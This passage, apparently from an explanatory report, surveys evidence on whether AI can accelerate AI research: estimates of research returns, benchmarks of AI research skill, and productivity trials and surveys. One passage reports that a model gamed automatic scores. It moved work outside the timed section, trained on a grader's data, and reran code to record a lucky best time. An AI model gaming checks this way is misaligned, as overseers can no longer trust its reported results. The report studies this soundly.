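Guzey and colleagues make a stronger case against the figure for the whole economy than against the one for Moore's law. The economy-wide figure relies on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In the United States this measure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. For Moore's law, they show that four adjustments could turn the 18-fold decline in research productivity into a doubling. But only the first, leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors, uses the study's own data. The others are guesses about new uses for semiconductors, falling talent and ageing firms. The study already allows for some loss of talent by dividing research spending by pay. Guzey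 and colleagues themselves think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant.

More recent objections use Census Bureau records of American firms. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that firms obtained more patents per dollar of research in 2017 than in 1977. A 1% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end. Firms whose patents grew faster also continued to have faster productivity growth. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) find in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that the return on an extra dollar of research in manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s. They infer that innovations now make rivals' products obsolete sooner, so each firm can earn more from research without the industry as a whole advancing faster.

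These studies do not overturn the basic pattern. In the data that Fort and colleagues use, research input tripled after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed relatively flat. The studies dispute the cause, which matters for AI. If good ideas are running out, automated researchers will run out of them too. But if competition or regulation has been absorbing the benefits, research itself may be no harder than before, and the economic record would understate what more researchers could find.

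### How fast AI software improves

To estimate *r* for AI, researchers first need the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Chess is a simple case. Developers updated the open-source engine Stockfish frequently between 2013 and 2024, and later versions need less computing to play at a given strength. An analyst can measure the reduction by running two versions side by side. The gains mostly came in small steps, with one large jump in 2020 when the developers introduced neural networks, so the average growth rate depends a good deal on whether the period includes that year.

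For language models the comparison is indirect, because nobody retrains every year's model at every size. Researchers instead collect models with known release dates, training compute and test results, and fit a curve through them. If a model needed 100 units of compute to reach some score, and the curve implies that 33 would have been enough a year later, efficiency has roughly tripled. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year, which means it doubles about every seven and a half months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests on a single scale to compare models that had never been run on the same test. Their efficiency estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

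Other estimates are much higher, partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Cunningham and colleagues also list a tenfold rate, which includes later stages of training and means that efficiency doubles about every 3.6 months.

Estimates of progress also depend on which models are compared. One method follows the best model of each year. Another takes a level of performance already reached and measures how the resources needed to match it fall over time. Later developers know that level is achievable, can read about the methods and can train on text written by stronger models. The resources they need may therefore fall much faster than the frontier advances, in which case the second method would exaggerate how quickly research produces new capabilities.

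These estimates all concern the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a third of the compute, training efficiency triples, but the developer's chips can't run any more copies than before. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of *r* for AI research use training efficiency, and that nobody knows whether returns are similar for the efficiency of running models. They want a measure that combines both kinds of efficiency.

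### From growth rates to *r*

Erdil and colleagues describe the estimates from dividing one growth rate by the other as rough. When there is more data, they prefer to model progress as a random process, with gradual drift and occasional jumps, and find the values of λ and β that best fit the data. This method also gives an interval. They estimate an *r* of about 0.83 for Stockfish. The table gives their 90% intervals for four other kinds of software.

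| Kind of software | 90% interval for *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer vision (recognising images) | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and those programs are very different from language models. The intervals for the two AI fields are compatible with either a loop that speeds up or one that slows down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concludes that returns may be high enough for explosive growth in software, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

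Models tend to reduce this spread to a single number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses returns of about 1.25 from the same work to set its parameter for diminishing returns. It allows that parameter to be uncertain by about a factor of ten, which is easily enough to move *r* from one side of 1 to the other.

It may also be impossible to tell from the historical data which input drives progress. Erdil and colleagues say that a measure of research input should at least predict progress better than assuming that input has no effect, but that often no measure does. For a chess engine, one could count the people working on the leading projects or everyone who studies game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrower count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, so it gives a lower *r*.

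In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers in the field, which leaves out computing power for experiments. They conclude that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which puts *r* above 1. Cunningham and colleagues include computing power and weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending.

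This difference can change the answer. Suppose software efficiency triples and the number of researchers grows by 50% each year. In the last three rows below, researchers account for a third of spending and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest.

| What counts as research input | Growth of input per year | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 1.5-fold | 2.7 |
| Researchers and computing power, which triples | 2.4-fold | 1.27 |
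| Researchers and computing power, which quadruples | 2.9-fold | 1.04 |
| Researchers and computing power, which quintuples | 3.3-fold | 0.91 |

Official statistics do not record how much computing power a company devotes to experiments, and an outsider could easily mistake a fivefold increase for a fourfold one. Including computing power also raises the value that *r* must reach for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 and a labour weight of one third, that value is 3, and the values of *r* in the last three rows are all well below it.

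Prices cause a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues can infer the growth of research input by subtracting the rise in input prices from the growth of spending. If software efficiency and research spending both triple in a year and prices stay the same, *r* is 1. If pay and computing costs instead rise by 10% on average, the same money buys less research and *r* is 1.10. If they fall by 10%, *r* is 0.91. So a modest error in a price index can change the forecast from a loop that accelerates to one that fades.

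### Can researchers replace computing power?

The weight to put on computing power depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from the choices of four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. That gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method assumes companies keep costs down, so σ determines how strongly their purchases respond to prices. The authors compare the ratio of research computing to staff with the ratio of pay to computing prices, and use the slope of the relationship as their estimate of σ.

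With computing power as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 2.58. If pay doubled relative to computing prices, this estimate implies that companies would use about six times as much computing per employee. Labour and computing power would be substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop a software explosion. With experiments near the scale of the largest models as the input instead, the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

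Both answers come from the same purchases. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' time, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. Buyers do this when they are using the cheaper thing to replace others. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a single experiment at their scale rose faster than researchers' pay. If that is the price that matters, companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

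Neither estimate is solid. PitchBook, the source for staff numbers, doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu based their figures for research computing on one press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This effectively holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate relies less on that assumption but fails another test. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should leave σ unchanged, but σ drops to about zero.

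The authors say that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but one fits that description poorly. When they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. This is too close to 1 to tell whether the two inputs are substitutes or complements. Taken literally, an estimate of 0.89 would put a ceiling on research input, though with equal weights on the two inputs the ceiling would be roughly 300 times the starting level.

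A simpler possible explanation is that the companies bought more computing per employee because larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them, with relative prices playing a minor part. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training runs explains much of the variation in their data, and twenty-seven observations are too few to separate that trend from the effect of prices. Companies' records of how they divide chips between experiments and training would at least replace the assumed ratio of one third.

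### Human researchers and a growing supply of chips

The historical estimates come from a period when computing power grew quickly, and Chan and colleagues note that this makes it hard to separate progress in software from the effects of scale. If some methods save little compute in small models and a lot in large ones, part of the measured gain came from buying more chips. Suppose efficiency tripled each year but would only have doubled with a fixed stock of chips. If research input also tripled each year, the estimate of *r* would be 1 when it should be 0.63. The estimate could also be too low, if a fixed stock of chips would have pushed researchers towards methods that suit it.

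The researchers in these records were also human, so past headcounts cannot show whether λ would be higher or lower for automated researchers.

Extending the historical series past 2024 will not fix this without a separate measurement of how much AI adds to each researcher's output. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, and they call 2024 a borderline year. In later years, a headcount leaves out a growing part of the work. If a company's software efficiency triples in a year while its research staff grows by 50%, counting only people gives an *r* of 2.7. But if AI also doubled each researcher's output that year, research labour tripled and *r* is 1.

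## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

To see what AI could add to research, evaluators can give a model a research task and compare its result with what people achieved. They also need to limit time and computing power and choose a way to score the result. The best models now beat experts on many tasks that have a clear numerical goal, but they do much worse when they have to invent a method or decide for themselves whether they have answered a question.

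### One task from start to score

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) give a full example of such a task in *TasteVal*. The example is not part of the real test, whose tasks they keep secret so that models can't learn the answers in advance.

In this task, a person or an AI model chooses training text for a small language model, selecting 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of web text in nine languages. This pool includes news and encyclopedia articles along with spam, cookie notices and machine translations. A fixed program then trains a model on the selection. The score is the trained model's average prediction error on cleaner text, with each language counting equally. The equal weighting makes languages with little text a problem, because the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

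Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a chip made for AI work, and must finish within 120 hours. The researcher designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI model, the same one for everybody, writes and runs the code, so programming skill gives little advantage.

The first experiment in the example gives every language an equal share and filters nothing out. Each language gets about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The coding model builds the selection, runs the training program and reports the error for each language. The researcher might then try removing spam, or giving Zulu a smaller share. The error reports use one set of texts, but the final score uses another set that the researcher never sees, which makes it harder to win by tailoring the selection to known texts.

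Jaffe and Sherburn calculate two measures from the final error. Suppose a deliberately weak solution has an error of 5.0, the best human expert reaches 4.4 and the model reaches 4.1. The model improved on the weak solution by 0.9 and the expert by 0.6, so the model's *performance multiplier* is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The *compute multiplier* compares how much computing time each needed to reach the worse of the two final results, here 4.4. If the expert needed all 40 hours and the model needed 20, the compute multiplier is 2.

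### Tasks with an automatic score

RE-Bench, from 2024, is an early test of this kind. It has seven problems in machine-learning engineering, and 61 experts worked for eight hours each to provide the human comparison, according to a table of benchmarks in *Buildrix* (2026). Eight hours is short for research. Jaffe and Sherburn also object that such tests mix research judgement with coding skill, so a high score could come from either.

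Anthropic runs a narrower test on each new model. The model gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 16.5 times and Claude Opus 4.6, 34 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

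Nobody reports how far a person would get with a month, so the results don't show that the model is 13 times as good as the person. Anthropic also warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program was. A company's own training code presumably leaves much less to gain, because engineers have already worked on it.

A model can also raise an automatic score without doing the task. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes moved the program's calculations outside the timed section. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the results, but something similar happened in ordinary work. After optimising some code for a user, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, which would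 count as progress if only the best result were scored, although the typical time was about 7.58.

On every task in the set, Mythos Preview passed the level that Anthropic expects a person to reach in eight hours. Yet only 1 of 18 staff surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 recent models had passed the highest human comparison on many of these tasks, and that Anthropic did not run the tasks on Claude Mythos 5.1. Tasks this easy no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one.

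Anthropic now also tests models on problems from its own work. In its CoBench test, a model sees the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at some past date, and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Another AI model grades the answer. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Even realistic tests may therefore rank two similar models in the wrong order.

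### Tests of research judgement

Anthropic has also tested whether models can choose the next step in an investigation. It picked 129 moments from its researchers' real sessions with Claude when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. It then showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Suggestions from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way because the sample was only 129 moments.

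Anthropic selected these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, which favours the model. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with win rates of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher overall only if the researcher was about to go wrong in more than two-thirds of all moments. A model that is right less often than the researcher can still help if the researcher recognises its good suggestions.

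Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which is that many models change their answer when the options change order. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a test of 502 two-choice questions that asks each question twice, once in each order, and gives credit only if the model is right both times. A model that always picks the first option therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

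In Anthropic's comparison, nobody carried out the step the model suggested, so the judge had to imagine the result. TasteVal avoids this by running every experiment. Its eight tasks cover work such as selecting data and training language models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. They then tested 20 models, with six runs on each task.

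Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This means it typically matched the best expert with less than half the computing time. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and results often differ enormously between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but excluding it from the whole comparison hardly changes the model's result.

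The two measures give very different rates of progress. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear change in pace. The rates probably differ because the last improvements on a task take the longest, so a slightly better researcher can save many hours. Models have become much quicker at reaching a good result, while the quality of their final results has kept improving at the same pace as before. The claim that AI's research judgement doubles every three months is therefore true only when judgement is measured by the compute multiplier.

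Jaffe and Sherburn also apply their result to the feedback-loop model of Cunningham and colleagues. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has grown by about 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This matches the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in the model, but that threshold applies to research effort as a whole, whereas better experimental judgement multiplies only the computing power used for experiments. In a fully automated laboratory, the loop would sustain itself under most of the values that Jaffe and Sherburn consider. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. They also assume that progress on small tasks carries over to leading developers' much larger experiments.

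### Open-ended research graded by experts

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left much more to the model than TasteVal, where somebody else has already chosen the problem and defined success. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and access to rented chips. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a *shadow evaluation*.

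Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including fixing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, and gave up the ambitious ones when early results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours. When AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although that model used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

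Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already published their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A more basic weakness is that no human researcher attempted either question within the agents' six-day limit. The original authors had months and far more computing time, so the rejections don't show how the agents compare with a person under the same limits. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the reviewers mostly objected to the choice of data and the reasoning, which more time would probably not have fixed.

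Anonymous peer review would remove some of the bias, but it is unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice asked two committees to judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

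AI judges are a cheaper alternative. Between August and November 2026, nearly 1,000 agents produced 936 studies on the research platform alphaXiv, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press. People chose the general directions and the budgets. In a blind test, two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human ones.

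| Average score out of 10 | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The AI judges rated the agents well ahead on rigour and evidence, the same areas where the human reviewers in the shadow evaluations found serious faults. Kirgis and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about these judges. Their AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but listed them among minor complaints and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

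### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 4.8 came close to the best human experts on TasteVal, with a compute multiplier of 0.84, but the two research papers it produced in the shadow evaluations failed badly. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the tests. METR found a similar contrast when it examined Mythos 5.1 before release. The model did very well in a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, but fell below expert level on a task that required open-ended research and a written report. METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models specifically for tasks like the contest.

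One cause is feedback. A model that gets a reliable score after every experiment can recover from poor choices, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to notice for themselves that their approach was failing. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the human experts had not faced the harder version.

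A clear score doesn't help agents much when the task needs a new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement in that paper, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is a high standard, because the human technique had already succeeded, and many researchers looking for an equally good one would also have failed. Results from a single technique are also weak evidence about others. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes another test, in which agents had 12 hours to design their own experiments and measures of success, and all five models fell below the target.

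TasteVal rewards skill at combining and adapting known methods, which is how both people and models did well with 40 hours of computing time. An AI reviewer with access to the research literature examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no truly new component in any of them. It found none in the experts' submissions either.

The weight each type of test deserves depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, tests with clear goals measure much of the work that drives progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at leading developers depends on open-ended research. Until that is known, neither a strong result on TasteVal nor a rejected paper can establish how close AI is to doing all of AI research.

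### From what AI can do to what it does

Test results can be too low as well as too high. A developer may spend far more on a problem than an evaluator does. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its compute multiplier rose by an estimated 38% (though the interval includes no gain), and each run cost 53% more. A developer can also run many attempts and keep the best one. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a single run beat the human solution to a task from a leading conference, but the agents were unreliable overall. Outsiders may also lack access to abilities that a company uses internally. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited what Claude Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research.

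Scores can be too high if models cheat or have already seen the answers. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to look for cheating and checked every flagged case by hand, but that would not catch cases the auditor missed. Later models are more likely to have seen the answers. For example, one of the papers in the shadow evaluations is now public, so later models may have been trained on it.

Even a perfectly accurate test would not show how much research AI does in practice, partly because that also depends on cost. An average TasteVal run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, most of which was the expert's pay. Both totals include $100 for forty hours of chip time. If a project needed $100,000 of chip time whoever ran it, replacing the expert with AI would cut the total cost by only about 8%. A company might still replace the expert to save time, but it would also need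 people to check the results, a cost the $282 does not include.

Heavy use doesn't show who is making the important decisions either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, and that agents could complete nearly half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Yet Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the central ideas they identified, though the models had helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the same group described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. One said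 that the main idea was their own but had started to work well only after the assistant suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

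## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up researchers

The most direct practical way to measure how much AI speeds up researchers is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns similar tasks to be done with or without AI, so that a large difference in the results probably comes from AI. METR ran such a trial in 2025 and found that AI slowed developers down. It tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but by early 2026 so many developers were refusing to work without AI that METR no longer trusted the method. Most later figures come from records of people's output or from asking people how much AI helps them, and are usually higher.

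### METR's trial of 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The developers had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

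An AI assistant can make a developer look more productive by writing longer code or by splitting one piece of work into several. Neither could affect this result, because the developers fixed the list of tasks before the draw and the result was the time each task took.

The developers finished 246 tasks, which took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed were by chance slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for that. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

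Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. METR also let an AI agent attempt some of the same tasks alone. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

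Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to other settings or later models, and developers now use far stronger models. The finding about perception remains more relevant. The developers believed that they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when they were working at about 0.84 times. They misjudged the effect of AI specifically, since their forecasts of which tasks would take longest were fairly good, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

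### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). In the table, a speed above 1 means AI helped.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
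| 10 of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so taken at face value, the data don't show that AI helped. METR still thinks AI probably did help, and by more than these figures suggest, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

Developers in a trial like this have to agree to do about half of their tasks, chosen at random, without AI. More and more developers refused, including some of those with the highest hopes for AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

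A trial can miss a large speedup if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the other nine show no speedup.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers kept such tasks out of the trial, it understated the average gain. But 12% is still modest, so the true effect could be very large only if the missing tasks differed a good deal from any in the data.

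METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use it, and one finished none of those tasks. Even if METR paid more, it would still be hard to tell how many hours some tasks take, because developers increasingly start an AI agent on one task and work on something else while it runs.

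METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the effect for these developers, and only very weak evidence of how much it has grown since early 2025. The refusals show that developers expect AI to help, but are poor evidence that it does, because developers in the first trial had expected the same.

Other trial designs would fix some problems and worsen others. METR could assign AI by developer instead of by task, which would stop developers from holding back particular tasks but give those who dislike working without AI even more reason not to take part. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but that would make the trial less realistic. Short, intensive trials at higher pay might persuade more people to comply. But as AI becomes more useful, getting people to work without it costs more, so trials become harder to run as officials' need for the results grows.

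### From code to finished software

Studies based on records of ordinary work don't require anyone to give up AI. Their drawback is that people choose when to start using it and how much to use it, and keen users may differ from everyone else.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes that developers submit for review), within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

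He and colleagues don't credit all of this to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed that month to estimate what would have happened anyway. They estimate that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising as the developer used it more. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted AI yet, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but both estimates were statistically uncertain. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They are much more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

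They also consider their result an upper bound for the industry, since the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects. The gain was 44% in code repositories started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, used large and mature projects, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

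Human review didn't keep up with the extra code. The company's pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, though this measure would miss defects that take months to appear. The company reached its target partly by letting people check less. A company developing AI could do the same, and its measured uplift would then rise while its staff understood less of what they were building.

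Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed AI's effect beyond pull requests, through the later stages of turning code into a usable product, with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the output of developers who adopted every type of AI tool, relative to what they would have produced without any.

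| What is counted | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The usual summary of the study is that coding activity rose by 180% and releases by only 30%, but only the first figure includes fully autonomous agents. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140%, which is still far more than the rise in releases.

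Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people still having to review the code, test it and decide when it is ready. They estimate a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If the two inputs had equal weight in the standard formula, an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise the output of the next stage by only 26%.

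Research has similar stages, from writing code to deciding what goes into the next model. If gains shrink from stage to stage as they do in software, a laboratory that measured its uplift in commits would report a 2.8-fold increase when the output that matters had risen 1.3-fold. Gains could shrink even more in research, because researchers also have to wait for chips to run large experiments, a stage that ordinary software mostly lacks.

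There are also reasons to expect a smaller loss. A release can contain more improvements than it used to, so the number of releases may understate the gain. Demirer told Eastwood that the bottlenecks come from ways of working that predate AI, and that companies can move staff to the later stages. A company he and colleagues studied did something similar when it automated much of its reviewing. So the factor of 1.3 is better treated as a reason for caution about counting code than as an estimate for an AI laboratory.

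Even finished work can have little value. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. Either the extra apps aren't very good or users haven't found them yet. The equivalent in AI research would be more completed experiments with no effect on the next model.

### How the question changes the answer

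Surveys take little effort, and for a model that only its developer's staff can use, they may be some of the only evidence available. Anthropic polled about 130 staff on the messaging service Slack, asking how productive they were with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. It reported a typical answer (the geometric mean) of about 4 times as productive.

Other figures from the same company and the same few months are quite different. When 16 staff rated the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, their median answer was a factor of 2, with answers ranging from 1.3 to 8. In a podcast released in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15% to 20%. Part of the difference comes from the models, but a large part comes from people estimating different things.

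A hypothetical researcher works 40 hours a week and used to spend half that time coding. AI makes coding five times faster and changes nothing else. The old week's work now takes 24 hours, 4 for coding and 20 for the rest. The researcher spends the other 16 hours building extra tools, such as a dashboard for browsing results, which would have taken 80 hours by hand. The team thinks these tools are worth about as much as 32 hours of ordinary work. The researcher could then honestly give any of the following answers.

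| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could you do your old tasks? | 40 ÷ 24 | 1.7 |
| How much longer would this week's tasks have taken without AI? | 120 ÷ 40 | 3 |
| How much longer would equally valuable work have taken without AI? | 72 ÷ 40 | 1.8 |
| If you lost AI, how many hours of work would you need for every hour now? | 72 ÷ 40 | 1.8 |

The answer to the second question is much higher because it counts the time the dashboard would have taken to build by hand, although nobody would have built it if it took that long. The last two questions have the same answer only if an extra hour is as useful as an ordinary one.

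Between February and April 2026, METR tested the effect of wording in a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median answer was 3x when METR asked about AI's effect on speed, but medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x across three questions about its effect on value. One value question was how many months the respondent would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI. Another was how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement.

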